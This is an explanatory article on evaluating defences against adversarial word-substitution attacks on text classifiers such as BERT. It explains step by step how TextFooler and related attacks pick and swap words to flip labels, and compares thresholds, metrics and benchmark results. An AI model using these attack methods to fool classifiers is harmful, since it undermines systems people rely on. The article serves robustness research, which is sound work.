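# Why text defence results are hard to compare when attack configurations differ

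## How text defences are attacked and scored

A text classifier is a model that assigns a label to a passage, such as positive or negative for a film review, toxic or acceptable for a comment, or a topic for a news story. An adversarial text is a passage that someone has altered, usually by a few words or letters, so that the classifier mislabels it but a human reader would still label it correctly. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a sentiment classifier based on BERT, a language model from Google, rated "Perfect performance by the actor" as positive with 99% confidence. When "Spotless" replaced "Perfect", the classifier rated the sentence as negative with 100% confidence.

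Defences are ways of training or running a classifier so that edits meant to fool it fail more often. To show that a defence works, its designers attack it and report how accurate the classifier remains. That figure depends on the attack as well as the defence, and an attack has many settings.

### The parts of an attack

TextAttack, an open-source library that rebuilds published attacks from shared components, divides every attack into four parts. The goal defines what counts as success, which is usually any wrong label but is a particular one in a targeted attack. The allowed edits (called the "transformation" in the library) are the changes the attacker may try, such as misspelling a word or swapping it for a near-synonym. The constraints rule out edits that stray too far from the original, for instance by requiring the same part of speech or capping the share of words changed. The search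 determines which edits to try and in what order, since there are usually too many combinations to try them all. A later survey, *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021), uses the same four parts.

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) formally define a successful attack in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*. Given a model F, a text x that F classifies correctly, and an altered text x′, the attack succeeds if a goal function G(F, x′) and every constraint C₁(x, x′), …, Cₙ(x, x′) are true. The search is not part of this definition and affects only whether the attacker finds an x′ that meets it.

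Before running an attack, researchers must also decide what the attacker sees of the victim model (the model under attack) and how many times the attacker may query it. A score-based attack uses the model's class probabilities, a decision-based attack sees only the final label, and a white-box attack also has access to the model's internals. All these choices, including the thresholds and caps, make up the attack configuration. The threat model defines what attackers may change, what they may know and what resources they may use. Ideally, the configuration is a serious attempt to exploit everything the threat model permits.

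### TextFooler, step by step

TextFooler is the most common attack in this literature. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced it as a baseline. It is a score-based word-substitution attack that replaces words with near-synonyms until the label changes.

1. The attacker deletes each word in turn and asks the victim model for its new scores. A word's importance is the drop in the correct label's probability, F_Y(X) − F_Y(X without w). If the deletion alone changes the label, the attacker adds the rise in the new label's probability. Very common words such as "the" and "when" come off the list.
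2. Starting with the most important word, the attacker collects up to 50 of its nearest neighbours in a space of word vectors adjusted to bring synonyms together. Each neighbour must clear a similarity threshold, which is 0.7 in the paper, although a comment in TextAttack's source code gives 0.5 for the program that Jin and colleagues released.
3. The attacker drops candidates with the wrong part of speech, then puts each remaining one into the sentence and compares the result with the original using the Universal Sentence Encoder, a model that turns sentences into vectors. Candidates below a second threshold go too.
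4. The attacker queries the victim model with the survivors. If any of them flips the label, the attacker keeps the one whose sentence is closest to the original and stops. If none does, the attacker keeps the substitution that lowers the correct label's score the most and moves on to the next word. When the words run out with the label intact, the attack has failed on that text.

Against BERT on IMDB, a standard set of film reviews, this procedure cut accuracy from 90.9% to 13.6%. It changed 6.1% of the words on average and needed 1,134 queries per review.

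Jin and colleagues also ran a version of the attack that skips the ranking step and picks words at random, keeping the share of changed words and the substitution procedure the same. On a set of short film reviews, BERT's accuracy was 11.5% under the full attack and 68.3% under the random-order version. The search order alone therefore accounted for a 57-point difference. A defence that only disrupted the ranking could presumably achieve much of that gain without making the classifier any less sensitive to synonyms.

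### The other standard attacks

*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) ranks words by masking them instead of deleting them, and takes replacements from BERT's predictions for that position, so it needs no fixed synonym set. *TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) tries both word swaps and misspellings (inserting a space, dropping a letter, exchanging two letters, or writing "0" for "o") and uses whichever lowers the correct label's score most. PWWS (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019, *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*) takes synonyms from WordNet and swaps names for others of the same type. It orders the replacements by combining each word's influence on the classifier with how much its best substitute lowers the correct label's score. The genetic attack (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018, *Generating Natural Language Adversarial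 Examples*) keeps a population of altered texts, crosses and mutates the most promising ones over up to 20 generations, and may change at most 20% of the words in an IMDB review.

These attacks differ a good deal in how many queries they use. In the BERT-Attack paper's comparison on IMDB, BERT-Attack averaged 454 queries per review and the genetic attack averaged 6,493. A query limit that barely affects BERT-Attack can therefore severely weaken the genetic attack.

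Attacks also differ in how similar a replacement word must be to the original, which led to an early misreading. TextFooler's reported success rate on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, was 95.8%, against 70% for the genetic attack, which seemed to show that TextFooler had the better search method. Morris and colleagues pointed out that TextFooler accepted word swaps with a similarity as low as 0.5, while the genetic attack required at least 0.75. When they held the constraints constant, the genetic search was more successful. For this reason, TextAttack's documentation now advises against comparing its ready-made attacks directly. The same mistake is just as easy to make when comparing defences.

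### What the defences do

Adversarial training adds attacked texts, or small worst-case shifts of the word vectors, to the training data. Training over synonym regions optimises the model across the whole region spanned by the vectors of a word and its synonyms. Randomised smoothing classifies many randomly altered copies of a text and combines the predictions. Interval-bound certification draws a box around the vectors of each word and its permitted substitutes, propagates the box's bounds through the network layer by layer, and certifies the text if the correct label still scores highest in the worst case. Confidence regularisation adds a training penalty that discourages extreme class probabilities, because score-based attackers use these probabilities to guide their search.

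In *Searching for an Effective Defender*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) group text defences into empirical ones, which have only test results behind them, and certified ones, which come with a guarantee. Certified defences include interval bounds and randomised smoothing. Their certified accuracy is the share of texts that the model classifies correctly with a proof, or a high-confidence statistical bound, that no change within a stated set alters the answer. This score depends heavily on the stated set. All but one of the certified defences in the comparison assumed that the defender knows which synonyms the attacker will use, which Li and colleagues considered unrealistic.

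### The metrics

Suppose a test set holds 1,000 texts. The model classifies 920 of them correctly when nobody has touched them, so its clean accuracy is 92%. An attacker then works on those 920 and flips 690. That leaves 230 correct, and accuracy under attack is 230 / 1,000 = 23%. Attack success rate is 690 / 920 = 75%. The two are linked:

accuracy under attack = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

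or here 0.92 × 0.25 = 0.23.

The denominators differ because the attacker has no reason to attack a text that the model already gets wrong. Alzantot and colleagues, for example, sampled only correctly classified texts so that the victim model's ordinary mistakes would not inflate the attack's score. As a result, success rates can make a weak classifier look more robust than it is. If a second model has 80% clean accuracy and also ends at 23%, the attack has succeeded on 570 of its 800 correctly classified texts, a success rate of 71%. That rate makes it look more robust than the first model, even though the same number of texts survive and its clean accuracy is twelve points lower.

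A(d, c) is the accuracy of defence d under attack configuration c, with the dataset and underlying model held fixed.

### Why every attack gives an upper bound

Users of a defence want to know its worst-case accuracy, W(d), which is the share of texts it classifies correctly under every change that the threat model permits. Measuring W(d) directly means trying every permitted change to each text. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) calculated in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* that the median IMDB review has 10³¹ possible versions, even when each word has only a handful of approved substitutes.

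An attacker tries only a tiny fraction of the versions of a text that the threat model allows. If one of them flips the label, the text is not robust. If none does, there may be no such version, or the search may have missed it. Every text that an attack breaks therefore also counts as a failure in W(d), but a text that survives might still fail under a better attack. This means A(d, c) ≥ W(d) for any configuration that stays within the threat model.

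Interval bounds can underestimate robustness, because they can fail to certify a text that is robust. Jia and colleagues therefore used certified accuracy as a lower bound on the true robust accuracy and accuracy under attack as an upper bound. The table gives their results on 1,000 IMDB reviews for a convolutional network trained in three ways.

| Training | Accuracy under genetic attack (upper bound) | Certified accuracy (lower bound) |
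|---|---|---|
| Standard | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| Data augmentation with random substitutions | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| Interval-bound training | 75.0% | 74.2% |

The worst-case accuracy of the network with interval-bound training is known to within a percentage point, but for the network with data augmentation it could be anywhere from 0.3% to 35.2%. Most defence papers report only the middle column, so a reader who sees 35.2% learns only how that network performs against one genetic search of a given size.

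Leaving out an attack can only raise the upper bound on accuracy or leave it unchanged. If a tester counts a text as correct only when it survives every attack, adding an attack can remove texts from the list of survivors but never put one back. In *New CleverHans Feature*, Goodfellow (2018) gives the example of an invented model with error rates of 3%, 11% and 99% under three attacks. Its worst reported accuracy is 1% when all three attacks are included, but 89% when the third is left out.

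Goodfellow adds that attack results should be combined text by text. If one attack succeeds on only the first of two texts and another succeeds on only the second, accuracy is 50% under each attack but 0% against an attacker who can use both. A table that lists attacks in separate columns can therefore overstate robustness, even if it highlights the worst column.

These problems also affect image classifiers. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) treats an image classifier's robust accuracy under attack as an upper bound that stronger attacks tighten. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022), another image paper, argues that an attack has no fixed strength and may be strong against one defence and weak against another. If so, comparing defences is harder still, because A(d, c) can be close to W(d) for one defence and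 far above it for another, even when c is identical.

The bound also holds only if the attack preserves the text's meaning. In one output that Morris and colleagues examined, TextFooler had changed "riveting" to "baffling" and "ride" to "motorbike" in a favourable film review. A classifier that labels the new version negative is arguably correct. When similarity thresholds allow such edits, a low score partly reflects changes of meaning and no longer bounds accuracy on texts that kept their meaning.

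### Comparing scores from two papers

Suppose one paper reports defence d₁ under configuration c₁, and another reports d₂ under c₂. Subtracting one score from the other mixes two differences, which come apart if one adds and subtracts the score that d₂ would have had in the first paper's test:

A(d₁, c₁) − A(d₂, c₂) = [A(d₁, c₁) − A(d₂, c₁)] + [A(d₂, c₁) − A(d₂, c₂)]

The first bracket compares the two defences under the same test. The second does not depend on d₁, because it compares the other defence's results under the two tests.

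In an invented example, one paper reports 52% for defence d₁ under configuration c₁, which lets the attacker change 10% of the words. A second paper reports 45% for defence d₂ under c₂, which lets the attacker change 30%. When rerun under c₁, d₂ gets 60% and beats d₁, although the reported scores put d₁ 7 points ahead.

| | c₁ (10% of words) | c₂ (30% of words) |
|---|---|---|
| d₁ | 52% | not run |
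| d₂ | 60% | 45% |

The first bracket is 52 − 60 = −8 and the second is 60 − 45 = +15. They sum to the 7-point lead that the two papers seemed to show for d₁. Under the same test, d₁ is 8 points behind, and it appeared to lead only because it was evaluated on an easier test.

The two papers do not report the 60% figure, and readers cannot work it out from the published figures. Without it, the second bracket could have any value, including zero. Even with it, the ranking could depend on how many words the attacker may change. For example, if d₁ scored 48% under c₂, it would lead by 3 points there while trailing by 8 under c₁.

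It is a mistake to build a comparison table by taking each method's best result from its own paper. Each result depends on that paper's attack settings, so picking the best one favours papers that included an easy test. Li and colleagues complained in their 2021 survey of defences that attack settings in earlier work varied in how they generated synonyms, the number of queries and the share of words an attacker could change.

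Results from attacks with the same name may not be comparable. When Morris and colleagues reran published attacks in TextAttack, the genetic attack succeeded on 73% of IMDB reviews against an LSTM (an older type of neural network), compared with 97% in the original paper. They had expected a drop because their version applied stricter language constraints. The trained models also differed, and the rerun covered only 100 reviews. For a classifier with 90% clean accuracy, those success rates correspond to about 24% and 3% accuracy under attack. Comparing two equally good defences, one tested in each setup, could therefore show a gap of twenty points.

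The other common mistake is to omit strong standard attacks, which can mislead readers even when every defence in a table faces the same test. Morris and colleagues trained an LSTM on 3,000 sentences from film reviews, hardening one copy against DeepWordBug, a misspelling attack, and another against TextFooler. Under DeepWordBug, the first copy (after 75 rounds of training) kept 44.7% accuracy and the second 40.1%, so a table with only that attack would put the first copy ahead. Under TextFooler, the stronger attack, the second copy led by 16 points, with 29.6% accuracy against 13.4%. However, the second copy was less accurate on clean text, at 61.9% against 73.2%, so it is not simply the better model.

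## TextFooler under loose and strict similarity thresholds

Raising TextFooler's word and sentence similarity thresholds can cut the attack's success rate by more than 70 percentage points without any change to the classifier. Researchers began raising the thresholds because they doubted that TextFooler's altered texts kept their original meaning.

### The dispute over meaning

Jin and colleagues had checked whether TextFooler's altered sentences stayed similar to the originals, and were satisfied with the results. Two judges rated 100 altered sentences from MR, a set of one-sentence film reviews, and 100 from SNLI as similar to the original, ambiguous or dissimilar. With these ratings scored as 1, 0.5 and 0, the averages were 0.91 for MR and 0.86 for SNLI.

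Morris and colleagues objected to asking people whether two texts are similar, because sentences that share nearly all their words look similar even if the one new word reverses the meaning. They showed crowd workers both texts side by side, with the differences highlighted, and asked whether the changes preserved the original meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They set the pass mark at 4. TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's averaged 2.70. An automatic grammar checker also found that half of TextFooler's texts had more errors than the originals.

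Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) were harsher still in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*. They sampled 100 single-word substitutions from each of four attacks: TextFooler, PWWS, and two that take their replacements from BERT's predictions, BERT-Attack and BAE. Workers saw each substitution with a few words of context and rated it on a 7-point scale. TextFooler did best, but its substitutions averaged only 3.47, and just 24% scored above 5 ("somewhat agree").

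Most attacks change several words, so Hauser and colleagues estimated how often every substitution in an attack would pass:

P(valid attack) ≈ Σᵢ p(i) · qⁱ

Here p(i) is the share of successful attacks that change i words, and q is the share of substitutions that workers accept. With q = 0.24, an attack that changes one word is valid 24% of the time, and one that changes three words is valid 1.4% of the time. Averaged over the actual numbers of words changed, the estimated share of valid attacks is about 4% for TextFooler and 1% for BAE, which is the basis for the claim that 96% to 99% of successful attacks do not preserve meaning.

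That estimate is rough because the formula treats substitutions as independent. It is too low if acceptable substitutions cluster in certain texts. Hauser and colleagues expect it to be too high, since readers are less likely to accept a text with several changes, even when they would accept each change alone.

An altered text can also keep its label without keeping its exact meaning. If an altered film review is still plainly favourable, a classifier that calls it negative is wrong, even if the review's exact sense has changed. When Jin and colleagues asked people to label the MR sentences, the labels for original and altered versions agreed 92% of the time. But in *Elephant in the Room*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020) tested label preservation separately and found that most of the six attacks they examined produced unnatural language and often failed to keep the original label, although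 TextFooler was the most consistent of the six on automatic measures of similarity and fluency.

None of these ratings is very stable. In a trial by Hauser and colleagues, many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserved the meaning of a sentence, so the researchers added a note explaining the task. In the study by Morris and colleagues, only about five of the ten judges, on average, chose the same answer for a given text. It seems safe to conclude that many TextFooler outputs are bad, but the exact share depends heavily on the question judges are asked and the score an output needs to pass.

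### What happens when the thresholds go up

Morris and colleagues used human ratings to set new thresholds. They asked workers about pairs of words at different levels of similarity and set the minimum word similarity at 0.9. With that fixed, they generated altered texts at sentence thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99 and chose 0.98, where judges on average agreed that the meaning was preserved. They also rejected any substitution that introduced a grammatical error. The resulting attack, TFAdjusted, uses the same greedy search as TextFooler. It measures sentence similarity with a BERT-based encoder rather than the Universal Sentence Encoder, so its 0.98 threshold is not on the same scale as TextFooler's.

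The table gives attack success rates against BERT with ordinary training. Yelp contains business reviews, and MNLI contains sentence pairs like SNLI's but from more varied sources.

| Dataset | TextFooler | TFAdjusted | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% | 71.1 |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% | 87.9 |
| MR | 86.6% | 10.6% | 76.0 |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% | 87.3 |
| MNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% | 80.3 |

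The altered texts were better with TFAdjusted than with TextFooler. Average ratings for meaning rose from 3.41 to 4.06 on IMDB, from 3.05 to 3.94 on Yelp and from 3.37 to 4.18 on MR. Workers asked to tell real MR sentences from altered ones were right 69.2% of the time with TextFooler and 58.8% with TFAdjusted; guessing would give 50%.

To find out which constraint mattered most, Morris and colleagues removed one at a time from TFAdjusted and ran the attack again. These are the success rates:

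| Constraint removed | IMDB | Yelp | MR | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% | 7.2% | 14.3% |
| Grammar check | 15.0% | 5.8% | 11.6% | 9.0% | 15.4% |
| Sentence similarity | 45.0% | 22.9% | 28.7% | 31.2% | 44.4% |
| Word similarity | 87.1% | 74.6% | 52.9% | 69.8% | 82.7% |

(The MNLI baseline differs by half a point from the one in their main results.) The strict word threshold causes most of the drop in attack success on every dataset. On IMDB, the attack without it succeeded slightly more often than TextFooler, even with the strict sentence threshold and the grammar check still applied. The experiment overstates the effect somewhat, because it removes the word threshold instead of lowering it to TextFooler's 0.5. Even so, a defence paper that reports the sentence threshold but not the word threshold omits the more important number.

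Morris and colleagues also printed ten randomly chosen attack attempts on MR. TextFooler succeeded on nine and TFAdjusted on one. Some of the attacks that only TextFooler completed were invalid because they changed the meaning. For example, it replaced "hardly memorable" with "just memorable", which reverses the verdict. It also changed "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film", which many readers would probably accept, but TFAdjusted found no permissible substitution that fooled the classifier on that sentence.

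### Greedy and genetic search under equal constraints

Morris and colleagues compared TextFooler's greedy search with the genetic attack's search by running both against BERT on 1,000 MR sentences, under each set of constraints. The average number of queries per text is in brackets.

| Constraints | Greedy search | Genetic search |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's | 91.1% (77) | 95.0% (3,226) |
| TFAdjusted's | 10.6% (27) | 12.0% (4,432) |

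The genetic search scored 3.9 points higher than the greedy search under the loose constraints and 1.4 points higher under the strict ones, but it needed about 42 times as many queries in the first case and 164 times as many in the second. Tightening the constraints made far more difference than changing the search, lowering the greedy search's score by 80.5 points and the genetic search's by 83.

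The genetic search's lead is small enough to treat with some caution. Morris and colleagues report TextFooler's success rate against BERT on MR as 91.1% in this comparison and 86.6% in their main results, without explaining the difference. That 4.5-point difference is larger than either of the genetic search's leads, so it is safer to conclude that the greedy search was no better.

Zhan, Yang and colleagues (2024) make a similar argument about attacks in general in *Rethinking Word-level Adversarial Attack*. They held the search fixed and varied the allowed edits. On AG News, a set of news stories sorted by topic, increasing the number of candidate words at each step from 10 to 50 raised attack success by 19% and queries by 121%. They point to an "improved" genetic attack whose designers both refined the search and raised the number of candidates from 8 to 50, so nobody could tell how much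 of the improvement came from the search.

### The same threshold with a different comparison

A threshold's effect also depends on which two texts the attacker compares. Jin and colleagues describe TextFooler's sentence check as a comparison with the original text, but their pseudocode compares each new version only with the one before it, as does TextAttack's implementation. An attacker can therefore move far from the original in small steps that each pass the check. TextAttack also skips the check for texts of fewer than 15 words.

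To measure how much this matters, Hauser and colleagues attacked 1,000 AG News stories and 1,000 short Yelp reviews, first with the standard TextFooler and then with a version that always compares the altered text with the original. Both attacks used a word similarity threshold of 0.5 and a sentence similarity threshold of 0.88. The researchers also tried higher thresholds.

They ran the same attacks on models they had defended with data augmentation. During training, they took up to 40% of a text's words, choosing those that most influenced the model, and replaced them with random neighbours from the synonym space TextFooler uses. They then trained the model on both the original and the altered text. The table shows attack success rates.

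| Attack setting | AG News, undefended | AG News, augmented | Yelp, undefended | Yelp, augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word 0.5, no sentence check | 88.79% | 55.58% | 91.40% | 38.46% |
| Standard TextFooler | 84.99% | 52.37% | 90.47% | 29.79% |
| Same thresholds, compared with original | 24.95% | 16.11% | 49.22% | 13.74% |
| Word 0.7, sentence 0.90 | 11.63% | 7.12% | 25.18% | 7.78% |
| Word 0.8, sentence 0.90 | 7.51% | 4.50% | 11.09% | 2.87% |

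The standard sentence check barely restrained the attacker, since removing it raised attack success on AG News by less than four points. Comparing the altered text with the original instead cut success by 60 points with the same thresholds.

Hauser and colleagues highlight the fall from 84.99% to 16.11% on AG News, which combines the effects of a weaker attack and a defended model. If the attack is changed first, the stricter comparison accounts for 60.0 points of the fall and the augmentation defence for 8.8. If the defence is added first, the stricter comparison accounts for 36.3 points and the augmentation for 32.6. On Yelp, the comparison accounts for 41.3 points and the augmentation for 35.5 if the attack is changed first, and for 16.1 and 60.7 if the defence is added first. No single split is correct, because many attacks would fail under either change alone. The defence clearly helps,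 but crediting it with the whole fall would greatly overstate its effect.

Their full defence also combines the classifier's outputs on eight randomly altered copies of the text. With this addition, TextFooler's success rate dropped to about 5% or less in every setting. These figures are less convincing, because the attacker searched for weaknesses in a model that lacked this step. Hauser and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker would face the whole system, and leave testing such an attack to future work.

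Strict thresholds also make defences harder to tell apart. On AG News, the standard TextFooler leaves accuracy under attack at about 14% for the undefended model and 45% for the augmented one, a gap of 31 points. With the strictest settings in the table, the figures are about 87% and 91%. The augmented model stays ahead in every row on both datasets, but this is an easy test of whether rankings hold across settings. Hauser and colleagues matched the augmentation to the attacker's word threshold each time, so the rows do not all test the same augmented model. They also did not rerun rival defences, such as adversarial training, under the stricter settings.

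Morris and colleagues tested adversarial training under both sets of constraints. They trained BERT on MR with 7,382 extra examples from TextFooler or 825 from TFAdjusted, repeated each run with five random seeds, and attacked the resulting models with both methods. Neither kind of training significantly changed robustness. Jin and colleagues had reported that adversarial training raised accuracy under attack on MR from 11.5% to 18.7%, but Morris and colleagues found so much variation between seeds that they suspected this gain came from a single lucky run. Seed variation could also explain a seven-point difference between two defences if each result comes from one training run.

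### Settings in defence papers

The settings differ between two defence papers. Meng, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks*, train BERT to give a text and its altered version similar internal representations. Nguyen and Le (2024), in *ADAPTERS MIXUP*, train small add-on modules on clean and attacked texts, then blend the modules in proportions that depend on the input.

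| TextFooler as run or described by | Word similarity | Sentence similarity | Cap on replaced words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues (paper) | 0.7 | Value not stated | None stated |
| TextAttack (default) | 0.5 | 0.84 | None |
| Morris and colleagues (TFAdjusted) | 0.9 | 0.98, different encoder | None stated |
| Meng and colleagues | 0.5 (default) | 0.84 (default) | Yes, size not stated |
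| Nguyen and Le | 0.85 | 0.84 | None stated |

The default threshold of 0.84 is for angular similarity and is equivalent to the cosine similarity threshold of 0.88 in Hauser and colleagues' experiments. Meng and colleagues limit their own attack to 20 replaced words. They mention that TextFooler also has a maximum number of replacements, but do not state it.

Undefended BERT on IMDB gives some idea of the consequences. Its accuracy under TextFooler is 13.6% in Jin and colleagues' paper, about 1% in Meng and colleagues' and 52.0% in Nguyen and Le's. The best defended model in Meng and colleagues' paper, BERT with contrastive learning and adversarial training, reaches about 23.5%. Putting these scores in one table would make undefended BERT appear 28 points better than that defended model.

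The higher word threshold probably explains much of Nguyen and Le's figure. They scored their models on prepared sets of adversarial texts, and how they built those sets may also have affected the figure.

Results can differ even when tests share default settings. Hauser and colleagues followed Meng and colleagues' recipe for adversarial training, and both papers used TextAttack's TextFooler. On AG News, Hauser and colleagues reported an attack success rate of 34.5%, while Meng and colleagues reported 25.1%. The two tests differed in the number of texts, the length of training and the cap on replacements, and the published figures do not show which of these caused the gap.

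Newer papers do not all use the same thresholds. TextAttack's ready-made TextFooler still has the loose values, so anyone who runs it unchanged uses them. In 2024, Nguyen and Le kept the default sentence-similarity threshold but raised the word-similarity threshold well above its default, as they report in an appendix. Two papers are too few to tell how common the loose defaults are in work from 2025 and 2026, so readers need to check each paper's settings.

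### Choosing between loose and strict

The argument for strict thresholds is that a classifier should not be penalised when an attack changes the text so much that its correct label changes. For this reason, TextAttack's *On Quality of Generated Adversarial Examples and How to Set Attack Contraints* recommends thresholds derived from human evaluation, although the library's built-in TextFooler keeps the original ones.

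A strict threshold also rejects good substitutions. Hauser and colleagues, who are themselves critical of TextFooler, object to the thresholds of 0.9 and 0.98 for this reason. Morris and colleagues set them at the points where the average rating reached "agree", but workers also accepted many substitutions that scored lower. A model that classifies a text correctly under TFAdjusted may therefore still misclassify it when a word is replaced with a fair synonym. Accuracy under TFAdjusted remains an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, but possibly a very loose one.

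An attacker who doesn't want human readers to notice the changes to a text has to keep it fluent and close to the original. Morris and colleagues point out that someone distributing an illegal PDF doesn't have this constraint, because the readers know about the alterations and do not mind them. Zhan and colleagues therefore propose two standard sets of allowed edits, a strict one for attacks that must escape human notice and a more permissive one for measuring robustness or producing training data.

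A strict test alone is a poor way to compare defences. TFAdjusted succeeds on only 5.3% of Yelp reviews against an undefended BERT, or about 50 texts in a sample of 1,000, so even a perfect defence could prevent only those 50 successes. A loose test leaves much more room to separate good defences from bad ones, but some of the difference may come from texts whose correct label has changed. It is better to run TextFooler at several word thresholds, always comparing with the original text, and have people check a sample of the successful attacks at each one.

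## Eleven defences rerun under one attack setting

In the papers compared above, undefended BERT's accuracy on IMDB under TextFooler ranged from about 1% to 52%. One remedy is to run every defence against the same attacks with the same settings. Li and colleagues made the first broad attempt at this in 2021. They trained BERT with eleven defences on AG News and IMDB, then attacked 1,000 randomly chosen test texts from each dataset.

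Li and colleagues objected that earlier papers used different attack settings and that most tested their defences against very few attacks. A defence might therefore look strong merely because it suited those attacks. They also objected to defences that rely on knowing the attacker's synonyms, so they gave attackers and defenders different sources of synonyms. This choice matters a great deal for some defences, including SAFER.

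### The four limits

Every attack had to keep the altered text's sentence similarity at 0.84 or higher. Li and colleagues took this value from TextFooler, by way of TextAttack, and did not test others. It has an odd history. According to a comment in TextAttack's source code, the original TextFooler program used a threshold of 0.5 but left out a step in the similarity formula, which should divide the angle between the two sentence vectors by π. To keep the attack equally strict after correcting the formula, TextAttack's developers converted the threshold:

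1 − 0.5/π ≈ 0.841

The benchmark's similarity limit therefore comes from a coding mistake, not from a judgement about how similar two texts need to be. Li and colleagues describe the measure as cosine similarity, but they ran their attacks in TextAttack, so they probably used its angular version.

The attacker could try at most 50 synonyms per word. To choose this number, Li and colleagues ran five attacks on AG News with lists of 10 to 70 synonyms, holding the other limits constant. Accuracy fell as the lists grew but barely changed beyond 50, which is also TextFooler's default.

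Li and colleagues similarly capped the share of words an attack could change, at 30% for AG News and 10% for IMDB. The percentages differ because the average news story has 44 words and the average review 208, so the caps allow about 13 and 21 changes. Most existing attacks had no such cap and sometimes changed every word in a text. Li and colleagues wanted the altered texts to stay close to the originals, but they also had a practical reason for the cap, since they said unlimited attacks were too hard for any defence to resist.

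The query budget was 50 times the number of words in the text. A greedy attack replaces each word at most once and tries up to 50 substitutes for it, so it should need roughly that many queries at most. For a text of average length, the budget is 2,200 queries on AG News and 10,400 on IMDB. The highest reported average query counts are 662 and 2,372, so the budget probably seldom stopped a greedy attack. The budget did hamper genetic and particle-swarm searches, which Li and colleagues tried and then left out.

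One weakness in this procedure is that the limits on synonyms and changed words came from attacks on undefended BERT. That model fails so easily that longer synonym lists add little to the attack. A defended model might resist the 50 nearest substitutes and still fail on more distant ones. The limits would then overstate the defences' robustness more than the baseline's.

### Results on both datasets

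Of the five attacks in these trials, Li and colleagues kept the three they considered strongest: TextFooler, TextBugger and BERT-Attack. The defences they tested work as follows:

- ADA (adversarial data augmentation) adds attacked texts to the training data, and MixADA also trains on blends of training examples.
- PGD-K, FreeLB, TA-VAT and InfoBERT train the model against small worst-case shifts of the word vectors.
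- DNE and ASCC train it over synonym regions.
- SAFER and RanMASK are forms of randomised smoothing. SAFER swaps random words for synonyms, and RanMASK hides random words.
- FreeLB++ is Li and colleagues' own variant of FreeLB.

The table gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under TextFooler (TF), TextBugger (TB) and BERT-Attack (BA), all in per cent.

| Defence | AG News clean | TF | TB | BA | IMDB clean | TF | TB | BA |
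|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5 | 19.1 | 23.5 | 27.2 | 92.1 | 10.3 | 5.3 | 5.8 |
| ADA | 94.4 | 38.6 | 43.3 | 42.9 | 91.9 | 19.0 | 16.1 | 7.4 |
| MixADA | 94.3 | 37.5 | 36.4 | 39.1 | 91.9 | 19.0 | 11.5 | 7.6 |
| PGD-K | 94.7 | 24.8 | 26.7 | 39.4 | 93.2 | 26.0 | 18.9 | 21.0 |
| FreeLB | 94.7 | 31.6 | 32.9 | 43.9 | 93.0 | 29.4 | 22.9 | 21.7 |
| TA-VAT | 94.8 | 31.0 | 34.2 | 45.0 | 93.0 | 28.2 | 22.8 | 19.2 |
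| InfoBERT | 95.1 | 31.8 | 36.3 | 42.4 | 92.0 | 19.2 | 12.7 | 11.3 |
| DNE | 93.9 | 28.7 | 28.2 | 42.4 | 90.4 | 28.0 | 26.5 | 27.0 |
| ASCC | 92.3 | 28.2 | 37.0 | 32.7 | 87.8 | 19.4 | 14.1 | 11.0 |
| SAFER | 94.3 | 31.8 | 41.2 | 39.3 | 91.5 | 39.5 | 40.0 | 38.5 |
| RanMASK | 91.7 | 37.9 | 45.0 | 49.5 | 92.3 | 22.0 | 18.0 | 36.0 |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1 | 51.5 | 55.9 | 41.8 | 93.2 | 45.3 | 42.9 | 39.9 |

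Every defence beats undefended BERT under every attack, but the ranking of the defences depends on the dataset. ADA, for example, ranks second under TextFooler on AG News and ties for last on IMDB.

FreeLB++ ranks first under all three attacks on IMDB, and Li and colleagues say it wins there by a large margin. Its lead over SAFER is 5.8 points under TextFooler, 2.9 under TextBugger and 1.4 under BERT-Attack. With 1,000 texts, each score has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the 1.4-point lead could easily be due to chance.

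### What BERT-Attack reveals on AG News

In Li and colleagues' tests on AG News, FreeLB++ ranks first under TextFooler and TextBugger but seventh of eleven under BERT-Attack, below the FreeLB method that it modifies. It leads the next defence by 12.9 points under TextFooler and 10.9 under TextBugger, and ties for the highest clean accuracy, so it would look like the clear winner if BERT-Attack had been left out. Its exact rank under BERT-Attack means little, because only 1.1 points separate fourth place from seventh. But FreeLB++ also trails RanMASK by 7.7 points under that attack, which is much harder to dismiss, especially since it leads RanMASK by 13.6 points under TextFooler.

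On AG News, BERT-Attack is the weakest of the three attacks against undefended BERT but the strongest against FreeLB++, the only defence for which this is true. A tester who saved time by keeping only the attacks that did most damage to undefended BERT would therefore have dropped the strongest attack against FreeLB++ first.

FreeLB++ still ranks first on AG News if each defence is judged by its lowest score across the three attacks, but its lead shrinks to about three points. It scores 41.8%, compared with 38.6% for ADA and 37.9% for RanMASK. All of these figures could be lower if a text counted as correct only when the model classified it correctly under all three attacks. The abstract's claim that FreeLB++ had the highest accuracy on adversarial examples from both datasets is too broad, because on AG News it is true for only two of the three attacks.

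### How the perturbation norm and the number of steps work

Li and colleagues ran the same attacks on every defence, but did not tune every defence equally. They used the original papers' hyperparameters (training settings chosen in advance) for the ten existing methods, but changed the synonym lists and how the smoothing defences combine their outputs. They made FreeLB++ by removing a limit from FreeLB, and tuned its settings on a separate development set.

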